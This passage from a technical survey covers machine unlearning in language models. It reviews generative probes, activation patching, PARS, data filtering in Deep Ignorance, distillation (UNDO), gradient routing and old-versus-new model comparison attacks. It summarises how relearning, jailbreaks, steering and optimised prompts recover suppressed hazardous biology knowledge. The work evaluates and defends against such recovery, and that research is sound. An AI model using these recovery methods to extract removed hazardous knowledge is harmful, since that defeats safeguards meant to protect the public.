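Another repair instead removed the minus sign from the score. This also raised the output, but more when B was absent (0.9 against 0.3 in the example), and the measure fell to 0.159. A tester who had tried only inputs containing B would have reported a recovery. Sun and colleagues faced the same problem when their WHP+ model answered yes to everything.

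The result changed when the compression step could learn as fast as the rest of the network. The size of B's contribution to the hidden state fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias had no effect. A linear classifier's score on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722, but adding a little random noise to the hidden states lowered its score to 0.502. Kaleem's simple classifier and relearning test gave conflicting results in much the same way when he trained his small language models in full.

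Samanta and colleagues also found that B could fade without any training on its own output. They took networks with B already suppressed and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution fell to 0.0025, because its signal disturbed those outputs and training reduced the disturbance. When they removed B from the inputs during this training, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. If the same held for language models, training on a retain set that contained none of the forgotten facts would not weaken them in this way.

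They warn against assuming that language models behave the same way. The features in their experiment are known inputs to a tiny network, and restoring the bias requires a copy saved before the suppression.

### Probes that write out the answer

The researchers who developed PARS look for hidden knowledge in real language models using what they call generative probes. They freeze an unlearned model, give it questions from the forget set, and train a separate decoder to write the correct answers from the hidden states of one layer. The decoder trains on 80 per cent of the questions for up to 50 passes, stopping early if it no longer improves. They then test it on the other 20 per cent and compare its answers with the model's own. They repeat this procedure at different layers.

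| Benchmark | Model | Methods probed | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2 1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Does the answer imply the true one? |
| MUSE news | Llama-2-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap in wording |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Rating by a language model |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. In this experiment, SAM is NPO trained to make the forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

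For almost every unlearning method on TOFU, the decoders revealed more than the models' own answers did. On the news articles, the decoders recovered some of the original wording at several layers, and in the final layers they answered more questions about the articles than any unlearned model. On WMDP, the written answers of models trained with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero, but the decoders still extracted a substantial amount of hazardous content from their hidden states.

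Most surprisingly, the PARS paper reports that RMU was much more vulnerable to the generative probe than its results on other tests suggested. RMU's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP biology was 31.2 per cent, the closest to guessing, against 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. Li and colleagues had found that it also did well against linear probes.

A linear probe takes a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so it finds a fact only if the possible answers lie in a simple order along a line. RMU disrupts that order by moving the hidden states for all hazardous text towards one target. If they don't land exactly on the target, the small differences between them may still depend on the answer in a more complicated way, like the trace that only the decision trees could find in Samanta and colleagues' networks. RMU also updates only a few neighbouring layers and leaves the earlier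 ones unchanged. A decoder can use more complicated patterns than a linear probe can, but it can also learn more of the answers from its own training.

### How much the probe supplies

The probing experiments show what a decoder can extract from the original models, which know the answers. They did not include a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten, so they don't show what the decoder would produce from a model that never learned the answers.

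On TOFU the difference could be large. The forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, so 320 were for training and 80 for testing. The PARS paper describes splitting the questions, apparently without keeping each author's together. If so, the decoder would have trained on about 16 questions per author. It could have learned from those that an author was born in Kuwait and writes historical fiction, then used this to answer the other four or so. Deeb and Roger required independent facts to rule out this kind of inference.

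The news test is less open to this problem, since one article rarely contains the wording of another. But each test set had only about 20 items, and zero is the wrong baseline for a model with no knowledge of the text. Zhang and colleagues' retrained model scored 14.3 for continuing novels that were not in its training data, because any two pieces of English share some words. NPO scored 0.3 on the news articles, and a decoder could easily beat that by writing ordinary news prose, without any information about the article.

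Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured in *TULIP* how much of the TOFU benchmark can be guessed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU without the forget set, then gave it each question from the forget set and the start of the correct answer. It predicted the next token correctly 61 per cent of the time. Much of an answer consists of grammar and words repeated from the question, so a model can score well on a test that counts correct tokens without knowing any of the facts in the forget set.

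In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one class, such as birds. They then identified the features that the original model used for birds and pushed the unlearned model's hidden states towards the original values of those features. For two unlearning methods, this raised accuracy on birds from zero back to 100 per cent. The recovery is not clear proof that these methods only suppressed the knowledge, because the same treatment raised accuracy from zero to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent in a model retrained without the bird pictures.

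Jang and colleagues explain that the retraining started from a model pretrained on a huge collection of images, which already had good features for birds. Their procedure may also have added some of the information being tested for, because it applied the difference between the two models' features ten times. Either way, the high scores could reflect either traces of the deleted pictures or what any model with that pretraining would show.

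### Moving hidden states from one model to another

A test that involves no training avoids the risk that a decoder will learn the answers itself. Kim and colleagues ran the original model on a forgotten question, copied its hidden state at one layer and one position, and put it into the retrained model at the same place. When the retrained model completed the calculation, its next-token accuracy rose from 61 to 100 per cent. Since its weights contained nothing about the authors in the questions, the missing answers must have come from the copied vector.

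Copying a state from the last few layers is almost certain to work, because by then the vector already points to a particular token. The earliest layer at which copying works is more informative. It varied widely between tokens, and Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should act at a different layer for each input.

The TULIP method finds the layer from which the answer remains the top candidate, then removes the part of the hidden state that points towards the answer's row in the output matrix. In one test on TOFU, comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained model gave a p-value of 0.89, against 0.14 for RMU (higher means more similar). However, the training removes the answer only from that one direction. The theorem from PARS's designers describes a model with information in other directions, which good output scores wouldn't reveal.

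Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy hidden states in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original, whose later layers can decode the fact. They copy one layer at a time and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. Copying from the retrained reference model shows how large the drop would be if the fact were absent.

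Suppose the original model gives the right name a log-probability of −0.1. With a hidden state from the retrained model this falls to −5.1, a drop of 5, and with one from the unlearned model it falls to −1.1, a drop of 1. The unlearning has then removed a fifth of the knowledge at that layer. The full score is a weighted average over the layers where the retrained model's state makes a difference:

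$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}.$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the drop at layer $l$, and "clip" limits the ratio to values between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is no easier to read than in the retrained reference.

Lee and colleagues checked the scale with models that had learned a known share of the forget set. On a Llama model with a billion weights, a model that had learned everything scored 0.002, one that had missed half scored 0.496, and the reference scored 1. They also tested how well 20 measures separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. Their measure did best at 0.971, where 1 is perfect, although one based only on outputs reached 0.947. Their measure's larger advantage was that it stayed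 more stable when they rounded the weights or briefly retrained the models.

This score can miss knowledge that a trained decoder would find, because the original model's later layers can read a fact only in the format in which that model stores it. If unlearning has scrambled the format without destroying the information, the score will count the fact as erased. Generative probes are more likely to make the opposite error and count erased knowledge as present, so the two tests are most useful together, with a retrained reference for both.

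### Training against the probe

PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression) builds the generative probe into the unlearning. Its designers add a third term to an ordinary unlearning loss:

$$\min_\theta\left[L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{l\in P} L_{\text{probe}}^{(l)}(\theta,\phi^*)\right].$$

The first two terms are the forget loss, here taken from NPO, and the retain loss. $P$ is a set of layers, four in the experiments, and $\phi^*$ stands for decoders trained to predict the forgotten text from those layers as well as they can. The minus sign means that the model lowers its loss by making the best decoders fail. The extra step added about two hours of training on each benchmark.

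These are the results on the news articles, where lower is better in every column except the last:

| Method | Wording | Knowledge | Wording after relearning | Knowledge after relearning | Best of 64 replies | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | – | – | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 57.1 | 93.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
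| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 92.0 | 40.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 88.7 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

Before relearning, PARS performs about as well as the better methods. Its advantage appears after 75 steps of training on some of the forgotten material, when it scores 26.8 for wording and 45.3 for knowledge. SAM, which was designed to resist relearning, scores 41.3 and 50.1, so PARS scores about 35 and 10 per cent lower. The PARS paper reports reductions of 61 and 19 per cent, which don't match its own scores.

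After relearning, the models unlearned with gradient difference and SimNPO had higher wording scores than the original model, so part of each increase is new learning. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual scores because all the models received the same relearning.

The benefit is smaller on TOFU:

| Method | Forgotten answers | After relearning | Best of 64 replies | Under a jailbreak | Retained answers |
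|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | – | 84.3 | 0.306 | 30.9 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 31.9 | 80.5 | 0.260 | 35.0 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 75.9 | 0.219 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 76.4 | 0.237 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | 96.7 | 0.241 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 73.7 | 0.198 | 34.7 |

PARS starts lowest but only ties with NPO after relearning. The scores for the best of 64 replies use the leak@k measure from Reisizadeh and colleagues. PARS has the lowest of these scores at 73.7, which is still high. Without a retrained reference, it isn't clear how much of that score comes from lucky guesses.

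The PARS paper measures how improbable each model rates the least likely words of the forgotten text, in standard deviations from the model's average for possible next words. The average score was −1.8 for the original model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods, and −104.6 for PARS. The paper counts PARS's score as better forgetting, but a model that had never read the texts should rate their words as only mildly improbable. Scores this low would let anyone who can see the probabilities pick out the texts that the developer wanted removed.

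PARS also trains against the same kind of probe that its designers use to measure leakage, so it may have moved the information to where a different kind of probe might still recover it. The relearning result on the news articles is better evidence, since the training did not target that test directly.

### Scattered hidden states as a sign of ignorance

All these tests need either the forgotten answers or a second model. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test that needs only a set of questions. They take a question that names Harry Potter, replace the name in a copy, and subtract one version's hidden state from the other's. This should largely cancel the effect of the shared words and leave the effect of the name.

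They then divide these differences into batches, find the average direction of each batch and measure how far the directions disagree:

$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine similarity between two batches. $D$ is 0 if every batch points the same way and 2 if the directions have nothing in common. Peleg and colleagues call this disagreement activation fragmentation. They expect a subject that the model knows to push the hidden states in a consistent direction, and an unknown subject to leave them scattered.

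Researchers tested ten chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models had learned about. The TOFU questions produced more scattered directions in the hidden states of all ten models, with an average gap of 1.20. The researchers chose the layer with the widest gap for each measure, which partly explains why the result was so clear, but a fixed layer at 80 per cent of the model's depth also separated the two groups of questions.

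The two sets of questions differ in more than what the models know. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so its 100 questions must cover at least five people. Repeatedly replacing the same few names would shift the hidden states in similar directions even in a model that knew nothing about Harry Potter. Harry Potter is also famous, and a model might recognise the name after losing the facts. The researchers added Star Wars as another known subject, but it is also a single, famous fictional world. A fairer test would compare one model's hidden states on the TOFU questions before and after teaching it about the people in them, so that the names and questions stay the same.

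Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare), then tried to recover the knowledge. Across 44 or 45 of these runs, fragmentation had a correlation of −0.51 with recovery through examples in the prompt. As expected, the examples tended to help less when the hidden states were more scattered. But this attack recovered almost nothing with any method or model, so the correlation is based on very small differences.

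For two other attacks the sign was reversed, and more scatter went with more recovery. Related measures of scatter correlated at 0.45 with recovery through an optimised string of text and at 0.48 with recovery through steering the hidden states. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a spread-out representation gives such attacks more directions to exploit, though they haven't tested this. They recommend measuring fragmentation before running real attacks because it takes little compute. But because the sign depends on the attack, a tester wouldn't know whether a high score meant more recovery or less.

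In the same experiments, gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B cut the overlap with the correct answers to zero but barely changed the fragmentation. This is consistent with suppression, but also with a model that had lost the facts and still recognised the name. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* instead compares the hidden states before and after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues ran both kinds of measure on their models. Fragmentation predicted recovery better for prompt examples and slightly better for steering, while the before-and-after comparison predicted it better for the optimised strings.

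## Models that never learned the material, or were rebuilt without it

The tests on hazardous biology described so far had no control, because all the models had learned the subject in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models that lacked this knowledge. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed text about the subject from the training data and trained the models from scratch.

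### Filtering the training data

The aim was to keep out the knowledge covered by WMDP's biology questions. The filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, and the rest (about 92 per cent) stay in.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and rejects those it scores as too close to the target.

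Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the "strong" filter, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the first phase and 9.36 per cent from the second. For the "weak" filter, they used the classifier in the second phase only, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, and they discarded 4.96 per cent of that phase's documents. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on the same number of tokens.

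O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can score 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This shortcut may explain part of some recoveries that other researchers measured on WMDP, though it can't explain the 62.4 per cent in Feng and colleagues' example. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options together, and compared the probabilities it gave to each answer's full text. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

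They found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. They report that this was more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Those safeguards included circuit breaking, which resembles RMU and turns the hidden states for harmful text at right angles to the original ones.

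This attack trains the model on the hazardous text itself, so a filtered model that improves is learning the subject for the first time. Its slow progress provides a baseline for interpreting fast recovery in an unlearned model. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text gave an even clearer contrast, quickly undoing circuit breaking but leaving the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

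One attack, which altered the hidden states directly, did raise the filtered models' scores. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model couldn't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for answering such questions.

They concede 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

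### When the prompt contains the answer

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. This matters for models that can search the web, although a person who can find the right paper could often read it without a model's help.

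The team also tried Roger's idea of teaching false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with drastic errors, and mixed these into the second training phase. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the true material under attack, but the false documents brought no compelling improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents helped the models pick up hints in the questions, and that rewriting each document separately made the falsehoods inconsistent with one another. Slocum and colleagues had likewise found that consistency mattered more than realism.

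Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behaviour. Another team trained models on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without being trained on any particular document, whereas technical facts come from a small part of the training data.

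### The same outputs from different weights

Filtering can't help a finished model unless the developer retrains it. It would be cheaper to train the finished model to behave like a retrained one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* under ideal conditions, with the retrained model available to imitate. They are a different team from the one that copied hidden states between models.

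In one experiment, a model with 100 million parameters learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model learned from the English alone. The bilingual model was then trained to give the same next-token probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When both models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, using ten different learning rates, the bilingual model picked it up much faster. An experiment with a larger model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction gave the same result.

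So a model can match the retrained reference almost perfectly, even on the forgotten material, and still contain much of what it learned.

Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. This network was about as slow to learn Korean as the model it imitated. Both imitators had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from their starting weights.

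### Why a new copy leaves the knowledge behind

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Liu and colleagues' student began as a copy of the original model, so training could change its answers about Wattenbach without removing the earlier computation that led to Rantzau.

A student with random weights starts with no such computation and learns only what helps it reproduce the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher still computes "Rantzau" in its middle layers, but its last layers give each of five birthplaces a probability of 0.2. The student receives only these five equal probabilities, which don't favour Rantzau. If the teacher had instead given Rantzau a probability of 0.0001, the student would also learn the gap between Rantzau and the other birthplaces, which hints at the hidden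 answer.

Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the knowledge first and distilled afterwards. They suppressed it with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes the probabilities of all tokens towards equality on the forget set, much as DF-MCQ does with option letters. In the language experiment, suppression needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. They then trained a new network, without labels, to reproduce the suppressed model's predictions on the pretraining text. The new networks relearned the knowledge far more slowly than the suppressed models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

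The teacher's quality affected how well the student resisted relearning. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8 per cent of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62 per cent of those it was meant to keep. The MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3 per cent and 80 per cent respectively. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt teacher's student, but much better than the RMU teacher itself.

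### Damaging the old weights to save computation

Starting from random weights costs about as much as the original training. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which reuses part of the old model:

1. Suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage all the copy's weights. The result is the student.
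3. Train the student on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With both set to 1, the student is an entirely new network. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 combined with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight.

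The noise mattered little, and shrinking the weights without noise could also work. Shrinking breaks the model, so distillation has to rebuild it and overwrites old computations in the process. Distillation doesn't train the student to rebuild the hidden computations, because they don't show in the teacher's outputs. Shrinking alone doesn't erase information, since dividing every weight by $1-\alpha$ would restore the teacher exactly.

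A larger $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, but each distillation step also requires running the teacher, so the real reduction may be smaller. In the same experiments, RepNoise and other methods designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect after 500 steps.

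These were small models with sharply separated skills. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, UNDO made the WMDP knowledge slower to return but lowered the score on MMLU, the general exam, by 4.88 per cent on average. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off. The team could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of what Google used to train the model, so they had to keep the damage mild, with $\alpha = 0.25$. At 0.35, MMLU accuracy recovered to only 37 per cent, compared with 55 originally, and at 0.6 it stayed at 25 per cent, the level of guessing. They expect a large developer with the original data to do better, but these results don't show how much of the saving would remain.

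### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A developer training a model from scratch can also let it learn the dangerous subject but control where it stores that knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking part of the gradient. When the model trains on text labelled for forgetting, only certain weights can change in chosen layers, and the developer deletes those weights after training.

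Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to rid it of those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the reserved neurons removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after retraining on 64 of the forgotten ones. When they labelled all of them, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also harmed performance on the other stories, and did more harm as more text was routed.

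A test on a model with 700 million parameters gave a smaller effect. The researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine", deleted the reserved weights, repaired the general damage with 32 steps of training and retrained the model on two hazardous documents. The loss on other hazardous text was still 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 for ordinary web text. On average, this makes the correct token about 17 per cent less probable on hazardous text and 3 per cent less probable on ordinary text, so the model was still far from ignorant of the hazardous material. The increase in loss was almost the same when the 20 routed words were left out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

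Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique and called it selective gradient masking (SGTM). Each layer reserves a few components for the forget set, and the label on a document determines what happens during training:

| Label | While the model predicts | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All weights are active | Reserved weights only |
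| Retain | Reserved weights are set to zero | All other weights |
| Uncertain | All weights are active | All weights |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights for retain text, so the rest of the network learns to process that text without them. The developer then permanently sets those weights to zero.

The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on the English Wikipedia, that was supposed to lose biology. Shilov and colleagues compared it with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything:

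| Method | Steps needed | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

All four models were the same size and received the same retraining. The filtered models show how long it takes to learn biology almost from nothing. The RMU model took about a seventh as long, which is strong evidence that most of the biology was still in its weights.

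SGTM's figure needs a small correction because the model was slightly worse at general text and might have learned any material more slowly. Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general performance, and the two relearned at the same pace in the later stages. They estimate that SGTM needs 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach a given general performance.

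### Mislabelled documents

Labels for billions of documents will inevitably contain errors. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of those it flags are targets. Filtering this cautiously removes a lot of harmless scientific text, while a more lenient filter lets through hazardous text that the model then learns.

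Routing handles missed documents better. Once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish from labelled stories, they also help predict an unlabelled Spanish story. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less Spanish from that story. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they routed the word "California" to a single number in one model's hidden state, that number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

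Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by training a model on English and Spanish stories, then deleting the weights reserved for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights, whereas filtering would have left all of it in the training data. In individual updates, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as the absorption account predicts.

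Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is far smaller than any widely used one, and Shilov and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the researchers measured only how well each model predicted text.

### Larger models

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports a better balance between what the model loses and what it keeps, and finds that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Shilov and colleagues had expected larger models to need more accurate filters, because research on deliberately corrupted training data suggests that a roughly constant number of bad documents can influence a model of any size. The token-filtering result is evidence against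 that expectation for now, but the paper warns that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. It calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends routing to several subjects. Its model has a shared core and a small removable module for each subject. The paper reports that this model approximates five models trained separately on filtered data. Text on a restricted subject always updates its own module but updates the core only with a set probability. Raising that probability makes the model better at the subject but separates the knowledge less cleanly from the core.

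This would let a developer give trusted biologists the full model and everyone else a version without the module. The developer must still decide before training which subjects might need removing.

### Knowledge that follows from the rest

Even if the training data were labeled perfectly, a model might work out what was removed. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. If only text about weapons were removed, a capable model might therefore fill the gap, but removing everything relevant would make it useless for biology. The researchers hope routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities, but accept that some loss of useful knowledge may be unavoidable.

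They argue this point but don't measure it. The Wikipedia experiment offers a little evidence for it. The model was worse at biology with the strict filter than with the weak one, so articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment must have taught it some biology. But many of those articles probably state biological facts directly, so the comparison can't show whether the model read the facts it learned or inferred them.

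### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even a model retrained without somebody's data can help an attacker who has kept the earlier version. In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (also known as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on a whole dataset and another on the same data with a tenth removed, to represent the model after a deletion request. The two copies differ mostly because of the missing tenth, so comparing them gives clues to the deleted text.

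For each possible next token, the attack combines the old model's probability $p_{\text{old}}$ with the new model's $p_{\text{new}}$:

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}).$$

With $w = 1$, this is just the old model. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. Suppose the old model gives Berlin a probability of 0.4 and Rantzau 0.3 as Wattenbach's birthplace, and the new one gives them 0.5 and 0.05. With $w = 2$, the score is $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.32 for Berlin and 1.8 for Rantzau. The old model would have answered Berlin, but the attack answers Rantzau. To avoid nonsense, the attack ignores tokens with extremely low probability under the old model.

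Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the opening of each deleted passage, or the question in the case of TOFU, and counted how often the attack reproduced the rest in full:

| Data and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
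| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The first column shows that the new model reproduces almost none of the deleted text. The text comes from the old model, and comparing it with the new one helps to find it. The attack is therefore not evidence against retraining as a way to remove knowledge from a model's weights. But if somebody has kept the old model's weights or saved its output probabilities, a company can expose a patient's record further by honouring a request to delete it.

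The attack was slightly less successful when the new model was also trained on unrelated text, up to ten times as much as had been deleted. Adding enough random noise to the training limited the attack to roughly what it could recover from the old model alone, but the new model then performed barely better on the retained data than it had before fine-tuning. A developer who filters the data before the first release avoids the problem, because there is no earlier model to compare.

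## What a formal definition of unlearning should require

Researchers use "unlearning" both for retraining a model without somebody's records and for training it to answer "I don't know". They disagree about how to classify the methods in between. Sun and colleagues call negative preference optimization (NPO) a form of obfuscation, Ren and colleagues list it among methods intended for removal, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, ICML 2026) classifies it as "output likelihood suppression". *Position* defines obfuscation as scrambling a model's hidden states or pushing it towards equal probabilities. This would include DF-MCQ, which Sun and colleagues offer as the alternative to obfuscation.

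Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by intent. Removal-intended methods, such as gradient ascent and its variants, are meant to eliminate the knowledge inside the model. Suppression-intended methods are meant to keep the knowledge out of the outputs, even if it remains in the model. They include refusal training, training on incorrect answers, RMU, and filters outside the model.

An unlearning method may not do what its designer intended. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, and cite an experiment on TOFU's invented authors. After unlearning, the model's hidden states for the forgotten authors formed a separate cluster, far from those for authors it had never been taught about. If the model had lost all trace of the forgotten authors, its hidden states for the two groups should have been alike. A useful definition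 therefore has to state a condition that the finished model can meet or fail.

### Matching a model trained without the data

The oldest condition comes from research on deleting people's data. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ the rest of $D$. Training involves chance, such as the order of the documents, so training on $R$ can produce many different sets of weights, some more likely than others. As Yoon and colleagues state it, exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights $\Theta'$ to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained weights $\Theta_R$:

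$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R), \qquad \Theta_R \sim \text{Train}(R),$$

for every possible $D$ and $F$. Large models can rarely meet this, so a common relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results without revealing whose data went into them. For every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

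and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged.

The strength of this guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Suppose an observer receives a model and thinks it equally likely to be the unlearned or the retrained one. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no inspection of the weights can make the observer more than 52.5 per cent sure which it is. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the limit rises to 99.3 per cent, which is almost no protection.

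The other number, $\delta$, allows for outright failures. If a company retrains properly for 99 deletion requests in 100 and returns the original model for the remaining one, chosen at random, it meets the condition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, even though that one request has no effect.

Yoon and colleagues also allow other measures of distance, including some that compare only the models' behaviour. Ren and colleagues' general definition uses such a measure, as it requires output probabilities as close as possible to those of the retrained model. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model shows why matching behaviour isn't enough for removal. Its outputs were almost the same as those of a model that had never learned Korean, yet it relearned Korean much faster than that model learned it.

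### What this definition would do to the word

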